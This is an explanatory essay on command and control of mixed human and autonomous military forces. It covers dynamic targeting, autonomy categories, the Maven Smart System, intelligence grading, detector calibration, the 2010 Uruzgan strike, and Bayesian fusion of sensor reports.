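# Command and control of mixed human and autonomous forces: trusting reports, confirming targets and keeping people accountable

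## Mixed forces, their chain of command and the steps from sensor to strike

A mixed force is a military force in which people and machines with some autonomy work under one command. The machines include aircraft, boats and ground vehicles that a distant operator steers, vehicles that steer themselves for part of a mission, munitions that can find and attack a target without anyone steering them, and software that reads imagery and proposes targets. The people and machines in such a force are normally far apart. A drone may fly over the front while its pilot works in another country, an analyst studies its video in a third, and the commander who can order an attack sits in a headquarters elsewhere.

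Command and control holds these parts together. *Mission Command* (U.S. Army, 2019) defines it as the authority and direction that a properly designated commander exercises over a force. In ordinary use, the term also covers the staff, procedures and communications that carry orders down and reports up. In the United States, authority passes down a chain of command from the president and the secretary of defense to the head of a combatant command, which is responsible for a region or a type of task. From there it often passes to a joint force commander, who runs one operation, then to the commanders of the force's air, land and sea components, and so on down to a single crew.

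Commanders differ in how much they leave to their subordinates. Under mission command, they state the aim and let subordinates choose the means. The Army traces this approach to *Auftragstaktik* ("mission tactics"), which grew out of Prussian reforms after Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, held that no plan could extend with any certainty past the first meeting with the enemy's main force, so the officers on the spot had to decide. How much control to keep depends on the job. A river crossing, where many units must coordinate their movements closely, needs more central control than a pursuit. The Army also tells commanders to weigh risk, training, trust and legal ambiguity. Commanders remain responsible however much authority they delegate.

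A machine with some autonomy slightly resembles a junior officer under mission command, since both receive an aim and some limits and work out part of the method. The Army bases trust on competence, character and commitment, which soldiers come to see in one another through shared training and danger, but a commander's trust in a machine has to rest on test results and past performance. A subordinate also answers to the commander for the use of delegated authority. Because a court cannot try a drone as it can a lieutenant, some other person has to carry the responsibility when a machine takes over a lieutenant's task.

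### An invented target, from detection to assessment

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine, distinguishes deliberate targeting, in which staffs prepare attacks in advance, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during current operations. The six steps of dynamic targeting are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Most of the decisions fall in the "target" step, and it helps to split that step into nomination, validation and authorisation.

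Suppose a brigade is holding a river line, and an enemy lorry-mounted rocket launcher has pulled into an orchard eight kilometres beyond the river.

A reconnaissance drone flies a search pattern by itself, and its software marks a warm shape the size of a lorry. The drone's operator, who may sit in a dugout behind the brigade or in a cabin on another continent, looks at the picture and reports the shape. The Joint Chiefs call a detection at this stage an emerging target, meaning that it is good enough to be worth evaluating. It may call for quick action, the slower deliberate process or more watching. If it turns out not to be a target, the staff discard it or enter it on the no-strike list.

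An analyst makes the identification, often far from the front, since US commands can draw on analysts elsewhere to support an operation. The analyst points other sensors at the orchard and compares what they return. This work has to give the staff positive identification (the degree of certainty that the rules for the operation require), a location accurate enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the launcher will stay exposed. Software can merge the feeds and attach the label "rocket launcher" with a confidence score. From then on somebody has to keep the launcher in view, with or without automatic tracking. If it drives under a bridge and two similar lorries come out, the analyst has to identify it again and may have to find it again.

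The targeting staff at brigade headquarters then nominate the launcher as a target, explaining how destroying it would serve the commander's aims. Software already assists with this step. In the Maven Smart System, the main US platform of its kind, one tool proposes which aircraft or gun and which munition to assign to each target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026).

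Operations staff, at the same headquarters or a higher one, validate the target. They confirm that attacking the launcher fits the commander's guidance and would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may fire), and that no list restricts the target. A military lawyer advises them. They also estimate the harm to anyone nearby, here the family in a farmhouse at the edge of the orchard. A computer can instantly compare coordinates with a no-strike list, but it won't detect that the farmhouse became a clinic last month if nobody updated the list.

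A named person with engagement authority, the power to order or permit the attack, must authorise it. The joint force commander decides in advance who that is. For targets that will soon disappear, the Joint Chiefs of Staff favour giving the decision to the command post with the best information and a direct line to the crews, so it may fall to the brigade's own commander or to an officer in an air operations centre hundreds of kilometres away. Software may rank the options for this person. With an autonomous weapon, the commander authorises the attack by activating the weapon, perhaps before anyone has seen the launcher it will hit.

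An attack starts with an order that the crew must receive and understand. The crew may be gunners or a drone pilot working far from the target. Identification continues during the attack in case civilians arrive near the target. A guided munition may guide itself over the last stretch and stay locked on after the radio link drops.

After the strike, an operator and an analyst, who need not be near the orchard, look at it again. They first assess whether the weapon hit and roughly what it damaged, and software can help by comparing images from before and after. A confirmed miss may justify a second attack straight away. Otherwise the staff generally wait for a fuller assessment before recommending one.

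A single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can carry out every step from finding a target to assessing the strike, with a much shorter approval process. As the sequence gets shorter, it becomes harder to say afterwards when anyone validated the target.

### Authenticating a message and authenticating a target

"Authentication" has two meanings in this work. Message authentication is a technical check that an order or report comes from its stated sender and that nobody has altered it on the way. Target authentication, or human confirmation, means that a person checks before the attack that the object is the intended one and that the force may lawfully attack it.

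A message can pass the first check and still be wrong. If the drone's software mistakes a well-drilling rig for a launcher, its false report still arrives unaltered, from the right drone and with a valid code. A true message can also fail the check. A patrol with a broken radio might borrow a farmer's telephone to warn that the "launcher" is a drilling rig, and headquarters would have no technical means of knowing who sent the warning. Authenticating an order to fire likewise confirms who gave it but not what is in the orchard.

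### Degrees of autonomy and the "loop"

Three kinds of system recur in arguments about autonomy, and they differ in who selects the target. A decision-support system gathers data and proposes targets or ranks options, but a person decides whether to attack. It need not be part of a weapon.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) allows the operator to select an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular tank formation, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Within those limits, the weapon may search for targets, track and prioritise them, and decide when to fire. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, operators in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025 chose the target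 groups on Russian airfields, and the drones could carry on to them after losing the radio signal.

The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Its 2012 definition said "human operator". The 2023 version drops "human", but the meaning is much the same because the department defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. Such weapons predate the current debate. Israel's Harpy drone, which detects and attacks enemy radars, dates from the early 1990s and arguably meets the definition.

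Many writers describe the same differences by a person's place in a decision "loop". A human "in the loop" must act before each attack can go ahead. A human "on the loop" watches and can stop an attack that the machine would otherwise carry out. With a human "out of the loop", nobody approves the individual attack or stands ready to stop it. According to Just Security, "in the loop" roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, and "on the loop" is closest to its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

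The department counts an operator-supervised weapon as autonomous because it can select and engage targets with no further input, even though "on the loop" sounds like a form of human control.

Phrases such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe how a force uses a weapon, but people often take them for facts about the weapon itself. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can run a whole mission by itself, as having an operator "on the loop". In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still made the final call on each target, which puts the human "in the loop". A change of orders could move the same drone from one category to the other, so outsiders struggle to classify a weapon after an attack. A 2021 United Nations report described attacks in Libya by Turkish Kargu-2 drones with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously,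 which the manufacturer disputes.

The phrases also don't show how much the person decided. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks in the area, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected.

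The most serious problem arises earlier in the sequence, when software searches for, classifies and ranks the targets that a person then approves for a strike. That person is "in the loop" by any definition, but the term does not cover what they saw, how long they had or whether they could have refused. Categories based on the weapon miss this kind of autonomy altogether, because the weapon may be an ordinary bomb with little or no autonomy of its own.

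### The spread of Maven and the planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Maven Smart System is the leading example of software used in that earlier part of the sequence. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for labelling drone imagery. Palantir has since built it into a command-and-control platform that combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. On the user's map, yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. According to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, which would make Maven a decision-support system.

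Maven has spread quickly. A May 2024 contract expanded it from a prototype with few users to five combatant commands, according to Defense News' *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024). In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, which brings stable long-term funding. Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reported that every Marine Corps command could have accounts from 1 October 2026, and that some 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that summer. Its uses now extend well beyond targeting and include logistics, readiness and budget data, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). The Army's standard training takes six hours for a basic operator and two for a senior leader, according to DVIDS's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming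 missions* (2026).

Officials' figures for Maven's speed explain much of the concern about human checks. Defense officials described using Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war, about one every three minutes. The head of the agency that then oversaw Maven put its capacity at 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware also relays a report that about 20 people using it in one Army corps matched the output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. If 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations an hour, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time. This estimate combines two separate claims, both from people with reason to advertise the system, and does not establish how long anyone spent on a real target.

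Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to join the eleven existing combatant commands. It is to have "service-like authorities" (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), meaning powers like those the Army or Navy uses to buy equipment and build a workforce. Three months earlier, Hegseth had put the Pentagon's scattered drone programmes under a single manager, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

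The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing it, and the team's two leaders set the timetable in a memo issued on 30 November. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported the main dates: talks with Congress about the command's powers by 31 December, a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027, and initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute, but the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* holds that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, though the special budget and buying powers may need legislation. The mission in the memo is to build and sustain large numbers of unmanned systems at low cost,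 which does not settle who may authorise an attack with them.

The people who design and run each force must decide how far to believe a report from a soldier or a sensor, and how to combine reports that disagree. They must also decide when a person has to confirm a target, and how to give that person a real chance of catching a mistake. They set how much the machines may do on a given mission and what the machines do when the link to their controller fails. After a wrong strike, such as the one on a school at Minab in Iran, investigators have to work back through these decisions to find who made each one and who must answer for the result.

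## Reading reports from people and from machines

Commanders rarely see the target. Their headquarters receives short reports from soldiers and software, and they have to judge how far to trust each report before anyone combines them.

### The soldier's report and its grade

US troops commonly report a sighting in the SALT format (size, activity, location and time). A longer version, SALUTE, adds the observed force's unit and equipment. A scout who sees a lorry gives the number of vehicles and people, what they were doing, a grid reference and the time. The format keeps messages short, and a staff officer can spot a missing location at once. But it has no field for doubt, so a scout who is only fairly sure that a long shape is a rocket launcher must say so in extra words, which the next person to relay the report may drop.

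Intelligence staffs record doubt in a separate two-part grade, with a letter for the source and a number for the information. Britain's Admiralty devised the system during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it.

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
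| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends on the source's record. In NATO's 2003 standard, as Dragos quotes it, A means a "tried and trusted source" and B means one that has succeeded in the past but still leaves some doubt. The number depends on how well the content fits what else the staff know. F and 6 mean that the assessor has no basis for a rating, as with a new informant or a claim unlike any before it, so they are not the lowest ratings on their scales.

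Doctrine tells assessors to judge the two parts independently, since a trusted source can pass on a false rumour (A5) and a known liar can tell the truth (E1). In practice, assessors rarely separate them. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a US Army field exercise from the 1960s in which matching pairs (A1, B2, C3 and so on) made up 87% of all grades, and B2 alone made up 74%. Some matching is natural because reliable sources are usually right, but a grade given to three reports in four does little to distinguish them. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course graded the information differently from the instructors about half the time, and a flow chart of simple questions did not help.

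Samet then tested how 37 Army captains, all near the end of an intelligence course, understood the scales. They filled in the same forms twice, two weeks apart. One form gave them half of a grade and asked how likely each possible value of the other half was. Someone who believed the two halves were independent would give the same odds whatever the first half was, and 10 captains did. The other 27 expected the halves to match. For example, when told that the source was a C, they thought a 3 was most likely and gave lower odds to numbers further from 3. When Samet asked directly, 24 of the 37 said that they could not truly make the two judgements separately.

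In another form, the enemy was certain to attack one of two camps, and the captains had two conflicting reports about which one. One report always had the better source and the other had the better information grade. The captains followed the information grade in 72% of choices in the first session and 78% in the second. They gave an E1 report about a 75% chance of being true and an A5 report less than 40%. They also disagreed widely about what the words meant. "Possibly true" meant a 40% chance to one captain and 80% to another. Samet suggested replacing the two grades with a single number for the chance that a report is true, which would take the source's record into account. Twenty-one captains liked the idea of a single scale and 16 did not.

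More recent work shows that ratings also depend on the question the reader is answering. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts to rate bare grades on sliders from 0 to 100. When asked how accurate the information was likely to be, the analysts rated E1 above A5 but showed no clear preference in milder conflicts such as A3 against C1. When asked how trustworthy the same information was, they favoured the better source every time. A sample of 175 members of the public leaned the same way in two of the three comparisons. An earlier study had found that people rate conflicting grades less consistently from one occasion to the next. Kelly and colleagues did not find this once they changed the scoring rule, so the earlier result may have come from how error was measured.

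None of the participants in the 2025 study saw an actual report behind the grade, and they might have relied on the code less if they had. A headquarters that uses the code would still do well to send a short reason with each half of the grade.

### What a machine reports

The same approach can cover machines. Britain's College of Policing already lets officers apply its "reliable" source grade to closed-circuit television. But a camera that only records is easier to grade than software that also identifies what is in the footage.

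A recognition system's report normally contains a class label such as "rocket launcher", a confidence score, a position with an estimate of its error, the time, and the sensor. The position error is usually a radius, and the reader needs to know whether the true position falls inside it half the time or nine times in ten. The time should be when the sensor took the image, which may be well before the message arrived. The sensor matters because an infrared camera and an imaging radar make different mistakes. A system can also be right that something is there but wrong about what it is. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of recognition in radar images, divides the task into these two parts, called detection and classification.

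Most misreadings concern the confidence score. A recognition system is calibrated if objects it scores at 0.9 are correctly labelled nine times in ten, and the same holds at every other score. Engineers train the system to tell labelled examples apart, which does not guarantee calibration.

To check, a tester takes detections whose true answers are known, sorts them into bands by score, and compares the average score in each band with the share that were correct. Suppose 200 detections have an average score of 0.9. If 180 of them are right, the system is calibrated in that band. If only 130 are right, or 65%, its scores there are 25 percentage points too high. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps over all the bands:

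ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in band b − average score in band b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in band b and N is the total. A result of zero is perfect. Because the formula ignores the direction of each gap, an overconfident system and an underconfident one can get the same result. A system can also have a good average and still score badly on a rare class, and launchers will be rare in most test sets.

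A system's confidence scores stay calibrated only while conditions resemble those of the test. Mist can blur a vehicle's outline, snow can hide its wheels, and netting can break up its shape. A system trained to recognise ten kinds of vehicle may give one of those ten labels to something else, such as a drilling rig. The scores also stop being calibrated if launchers are rarer at the front than in the test data, and any calculation that combines reports has to account for this.

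Armed forces publish few measurements of this kind, and much of the open evidence comes from driving. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared several object detectors in clear weather, rain, fog and snow and at night. Faster R-CNN, a widely used design, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.20 in clear weather and 0.28 in rain. The highest ECE in the comparison rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. The lighter YOLO detectors kept a low ECE throughout, so not every detector becomes overconfident in bad weather. But a YOLO detector was still worse at finding objects at night, and its confidence scores, though fairly reliable for the objects it reported, gave no information about those it missed.

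A detector gives no score to an object it misses. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses a detector tuned on one set of road images and tested on another, where most of its errors were missed objects. It also describes an experiment in fog in which recalibration improved a detector's scores, but the detector still located objects less accurately. Both teams chose their cut-off scores using familiar data, so neither could guarantee a particular miss rate in new conditions. A commander should therefore not read an empty screen as a report that the orchard is empty.

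Radar detectors also tend to be overconfident when echoes differ from the training data, and may give high scores to the wrong class, according to *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026). This is hard to check in the field because nobody there has the true answers. Some methods estimate accuracy from the scores alone, but they assume that a given echo is as likely to come from a given object as it was in training. That assumption can fail when new clutter appears on the ground, which is when the estimate is most needed.

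Designers can at least say what kind of number their system reports. The software in *Integrated Design and Reproducible Feasibility Analysis of a Four-Wheel Rover* (2026) gives a class and a margin that its documentation calls uncalibrated, and it does not present the margin as a probability. A military display could do the same and also list the conditions in which the system has been tested.

### What must travel with the report

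Whether a person or a machine made it, a report needs four pieces of information attached to it all the way up the chain:

- The original source. If three headquarters repeat one drone's picture, the commander still has one source.
- The time of the observation, as well as the time of each later message. The record on the school at Minab was out of date.
- What the observer saw, kept apart from what the observer concluded. "A man holding a long object" is an observation, and "an armed insurgent" is a conclusion.
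- Every person or program that has changed the report, and what they changed. Translation, summary, image compression and automatic relabelling all count.

When British police staff remove details that might expose an informant, they create a new report with its own number. The College of Policing tells them to cross-reference it to the original, which they store securely. A military system could also link edited reports to their originals, so that a commander with the right clearance could open the first version.

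### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters fired on three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians in the mountains of Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The attack killed up to 23 of them and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). Major General Timothy McHale led the military investigation. The Pentagon released the investigation's file of more than 2,000 pages, partly blacked out, after a court challenge by the American Civil Liberties Union. In *Under Afghan Skies (1)* (Geographical Imaginations), the geographer Derek Gregory uses that file to begin a long reconstruction of the attack, detailed enough to follow single remarks from one person to the next.

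A US special forces captain leading a search of the village of Khod could not see the vehicles, but a Predator drone was filming them. Its crew sat at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, while image analysts known as screeners watched the same video in Florida. The screeners typed their findings into a chat window, and the crew's intelligence coordinator read them out. The pilot then radioed an air controller beside the captain. The screeners had no direct line to the captain or the controller, so they could not hear how the pilot relayed their messages.

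Many of the people involved already expected an attack when the screeners first mentioned children. Intercepted radio talk suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering, and Afghan soldiers with the captain thought the vehicles were bringing reinforcements. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the screeners reported a possible weapon on one man at 5:34 a.m., and the pilot passed this on immediately. At 5:36 they reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and two minutes later, two. The sensor operator, who aimed the camera, swore and doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot asked why the screeners had not said "possible child". He then told the controller about a possible rifle and "two possible children".

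The pilot may have added that "possible". The full chat log is not public, but when an intelligence sergeant read the messages aloud to McHale's team, the screeners' mentions of children were unqualified. The sergeant later maintained that every such call before the strike had been a "possible". The pilot told investigators that the crew would report a "possible" to the controller if unsure of a screener's call.

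The crew treated evidence of danger differently. At 5:41, after seeing what looked like a scuffle, the pilot reported the "potential use of human shields" without asking the screeners. At 5:36 an operations centre at Kandahar had logged the captain's report that 43 to 55 people were carrying weapons, described as positively identified from the drone video. When the crew could not see any weapons, they supposed the men had hidden them. The sensor operator took the passengers' stop for dawn prayers as a sign of the Taliban.

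The captain's request for helicopters also changed as it was passed on. He had asked for them as a precaution, but their crews were told that troops were already in contact with the enemy. On the way, the crews talked about trucks with heavy weapons and 35 to 50 Taliban.

After two jets flew over, the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. At about 7:10 the lead screener wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far from the American troops to be outflanking them. The coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell. The pilot never passed the screener's view to the controller. He later defended not doing so as the safest course for the troops on the ground.

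Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011) recounts that at 7:38 the pilot radioed the screeners' count as 21 "military age males", no females and two possible children. The controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. Without consulting the screeners, the sensor operator answered that they looked like adolescents, and the pilot told the controller "early teens". The screeners then revised their count to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The screeners had also missed several women in the vehicles, so even an exact relay of their words would have left the controller misinformed.

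Officers at Kandahar were more cautious. Their military lawyer asked how far the vehicles were from the captain's team, and a sergeant measured the distance at 12.8 kilometres. The lawyer saw no hostile act or intent in the video and advised a show of force. The officers agreed to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles, but the captain did not know this. To reach him, they would have had to send a chat message to the drone crew, have the pilot relay it by radio, and wait for the captain to switch on his satellite phone. The captain believed the vehicles could reach him within 15 to 20 minutes, but one of the helicopter pilots thought the drive would take about three hours.

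The captain cleared the helicopters to attack. According to the account reproduced in Dead Wild Roses' *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015), the helicopter crews had heard about three identified weapons and 21 men of military age, but not about adolescents or children. The crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing. Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians* says nobody reported the civilian casualties for nearly 12 hours.

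McHale found that the drone crew had reported inaccurately and had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was harmless. An investigator on McHale's team counted 13 places where the crew had altered the screeners' assessments. McHale also blamed the command posts in Afghanistan for failing to give the captain the analysis he needed. The crew's commanding officer objected that the controller on the ground had been leaning towards a strike before the crew joined in. Geographical Imaginations finds merit in both views, since the crew was given a story about an attack and then strengthened it. McHale's recommendations included dropping the term "military-age male", because it had come to imply hostility.

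A similar gap appeared eight years later, before a US strike at El Buur, Somalia, in 2018. Analysts disagreed about how many people they could see, and the disagreement never reached the people who needed to know about it. In a military record of the review, which The Intercept published, staff are asked to report any discrepancy to the task force at whatever stage of a strike they notice it, and analysts are told that accuracy matters more than speed.

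### One lorry, two reports

The example of the lorry in the orchard, from the invented river battle, shows how the grades apply to both human and machine sources. A patrol on a nearby hill and a drone overhead have each seen the lorry through morning mist.

| | Patrol's report | Drone's report |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Sergeant with binoculars, 1,500 metres away | Infrared camera and recognition software |
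| Time of observation | 6:12 | 6:25 |
| Observed | One six-wheeled lorry under netting, a long frame on its back, two people | One warm, lorry-sized shape with a long upper part |
| Concluded | "Probably a rocket launcher" | "Rocket launcher", score 0.91 |
| Position | Within about 100 metres, read off a map | Within 15 metres, nine times in ten |
| Changes since | Radio operator shortened the wording; original in the log | Software compressed the video; original on the drone |
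| Source grade | B | F for the label |
| Information grade | 3 | 3 |

The sergeant has usually been right before and so gets a B. The software gets an F for its label because its makers tested it in clear summer weather and nobody knows how it performs in mist. The F applies only to the label, so the analyst can give the drone's positions a better grade if they have a good record in these conditions.

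Both reports get a 3 because a launcher is plausible there, but a drilling rig would fit the same description. The score of 0.91 does not change the drone's 3 to a 1, because a 1 requires confirmation from another source. The sergeant's report may not count as confirmation, since both the sergeant and the drone may have mistaken the same long frame for a launcher.

If the brigade reads the two reports at 6:40, the newer one is 15 minutes old. A lorry driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 10 kilometres away by then, so the analyst needs to look at the orchard again before the staff nominate anything in it as a target.

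## Combining reports into one identification

The sergeant and the drone each reported a lorry in the orchard, but the two reports may not describe the same lorry. The analyst has to decide whether they do before using both to identify it. Engineers call this process of matching and combining reports data fusion. If it succeeds, it produces a single record of the object with one identity.

### From separate reports to one track

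That record, called a track, has a number, an estimated position, a course and speed, and an identity. Each new report either updates an existing track or starts a new one. To decide which, the software predicts where the tracked object should be by now, measures the distance from there to the reported position, and compares that distance with the likely error in both positions.

The sergeant's reported position was accurate to about 100 metres and the drone's to about 15. If both figures have the same confidence level, two reports of one parked lorry could differ by about √(100² + 15²), or 101 metres. Positions 80 metres apart would therefore fit a single lorry, while positions 600 metres apart would suggest two. But 13 minutes passed between the sightings, and the first lorry could have moved. Unless somebody kept it in view, the second sighting could be of nearly any lorry in the district.

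Once the software has matched two reports, it averages their positions, weighting each by the inverse of its squared error. The drone's position would get about 98% of the weight here.

A bad match can give one launcher two tracks, so it looks like two launchers, or put two vehicles under one track. When vehicles pass close to each other, the software may also swap their tracks. A label such as "hostile" then moves to the wrong vehicle, and an analyst who looks only at the label can't detect the mistake.

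Ships, aircraft and missile batteries also exchange tracks by data link, so each crew can see objects beyond the range of its own radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, warned that people tend to assume these exchanges work. It reviewed the air defences used in Iraq in 2003 and concluded that the links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors "are simply not there".

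### Identity categories

NATO forces label tracks with a common set of identities, which the alliance defines in a standard called STANAG 1241.

| Identity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has yet tried to identify the track |
| Unknown | Somebody has evaluated the track and could not identify it |
| Assumed friend | Its behaviour, origin or characteristics suggest a friend |
| Friend | It belongs to a declared friendly force |
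| Neutral | It appears neither to support nor to oppose friendly forces |
| Suspect | Its behaviour, origin or characteristics suggest a possible enemy |
| Hostile | It belongs to an opposing force and contributes to a threat |

An object's identity is whose side it is on, which is separate from its type. "Rocket launcher" is a type, and both armies at the river may own the same model. "Unknown" means the object could not be identified, which is not evidence that it is an enemy. Even identifying an object as "hostile" does not authorise anyone to fire, because that decision belongs to the person with engagement authority.

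### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Suppose that 10,000 vehicles pass through the brigade's sector and 100 of them are rocket launchers. The drone's software flags 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. It therefore flags 95 launchers and 495 other vehicles. Only 95 of the 590 flagged vehicles are launchers, so a flagged vehicle has a 16% chance of being one.

The result is so low because only 1% of everything the sensor examines is a true target, a share called the base rate. If engineers tested the same software on 100 launchers and 100 other vehicles, it would produce 95 correct flags and five false ones, and they could correctly report that 95% of its flags were right. A confidence score calibrated on that test would be far too high at the river.

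Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that makes it easy to add more reports:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance that the vehicle is a launcher divided by the chance that it is not, so a base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is how often such a report would arrive if the vehicle were a launcher, divided by how often it would arrive if the vehicle were something else. For the drone's flag, this is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Multiplying the odds by 19 raises them to 19 to 99, so the probability that the vehicle is a launcher is 19 / (19 + 99), or about 16%.

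An observer on the hill, who doesn't know about the drone's flag, then looks at the same vehicle. This observer recognises 80% of launchers and mistakes 10% of other vehicles for launchers, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. If the observer also reports a launcher, the odds become 19 × 8 to 99, or 152 to 99, and the probability rises to 61%. A commander who attacked every vehicle on this much evidence would hit the wrong vehicle about four times in ten. If a second independent observer of the same quality also reported a launcher, the probability would rise to 92%.

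A conflicting report also changes the probability. The observer fails to recognise 20% of launchers and correctly rules out 90% of other vehicles, so "not a launcher" has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.9, or 0.22. After the drone's flag, that answer would lower the probability that the vehicle is a launcher from 16% to 4%.

The starting odds depend on what the staff already know. If one in ten vehicles parked in orchards is a launcher, the starting odds for a vehicle in an orchard are 1 to 9, and a flag raises them to 19 to 9, or 68%. The analyst must not count the orchard again later as a suspicious circumstance, because the starting odds already include it.

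### Reports that share a source

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only for independent reports. Two reports are independent if, for a given true vehicle type, an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. The sergeant's and the drone's reports may not be independent, even if the two never communicate, because both saw the same long frame.

Independence is easily lost when the observer sees the machine's label first. Suppose that observers who have seen the label agree with 90% of the correct flags but also with 45% of the false ones. Their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2, not 8, so the odds are 38 to 99 and the probability is 28% instead of 61%. The report would read the same in both cases, so to find the right ratio, a force has to run trials in which observers see some wrong labels.

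A worse error is to count one report twice. The drone might send its flag directly to brigade headquarters and also to an air operations centre, which forwards it under its own name. A system that treats these as two sources calculates odds of 19 × 19 to 99 and shows 78%, when the true figure is still 16%. The duplicate adds more apparent certainty than an independent human observer would, although nobody has looked at the vehicle again. People can make the same mistake without software. At Uruzgan, an operations centre logged weapons as positively identified from drone video, and anyone who read the entry without knowing its origin could have taken it for a second source.

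The simplest safeguard is to give every observation a permanent number, so the receiving system can discard repeats. Many data links also make one unit, normally the one with the best data, responsible for reporting each track. The other units report it only if they have better data or disagree about its identity.

When headquarters combine evidence before passing it on, the level above has to correct for any source they share. Suppose one brigade has used both the drone's flag and the independent observer, for a combined ratio of 152, and its neighbour has used only the flag, for a ratio of 19. If the division above them multiplies the two ratios, it counts the flag twice and gets 2,888, which gives a probability of 97%. It has to divide by the flag's ratio of 19, which brings the combined ratio back to 152 and the probability to 61%. It can do this only if both brigades list their sources.

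When nobody can reconstruct the history, a more cautious formula takes the geometric mean of the ratios instead of their product. Two copies of the flag then give √(19 × 19) = 19, which is correct. But the formula also discards good evidence. With equal weights, the flag and an independent observer who agrees with it give √(19 × 8), about 12, and a probability of 11%, which is lower than for the flag alone.

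None of these measures removes a shared cause of error. Two drones with the same recognition software count as two sources, each with its own set of observation numbers, but both may mistake a drilling rig for a launcher.

### How NATO's method combines evidence

NATO's standard for combining identification evidence, STANAG 4162, applies Bayes' rule to several possible identities at once. Specialists enter in advance how often each source would give each possible answer when observing a friend, a neutral or an enemy. The system multiplies these figures by the starting probabilities and scales the results to add up to 100%. It then uses decision rules, which the force has also set in advance, to convert the probabilities into one of the identities shown to operators.

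Identification friend or foe (IFF) is one source of information for identifying aircraft. A radar site sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. In this invented example, an aircraft does not reply to the encrypted signal and is flying outside the approved routes.

| | Friend | Neutral | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 90% | 8% | 2% |
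| Chance of no encrypted reply | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of being off the approved routes | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| Final probability | 12% | 44% | 44% |

The aircraft is probably not a friend, but it is as likely to be an airliner as an enemy. A system that tested only for friends could have led its operators to treat it as hostile.

Like any such calculation, the same example treats silence and straying off course as independent. A damaged friendly aircraft with an electrical fault might well do both, and the correct probability that the aircraft is a friend would then be higher than 12%. The method also needs realistic error rates, and a transponder that works on a test range may fail more often after months at war.

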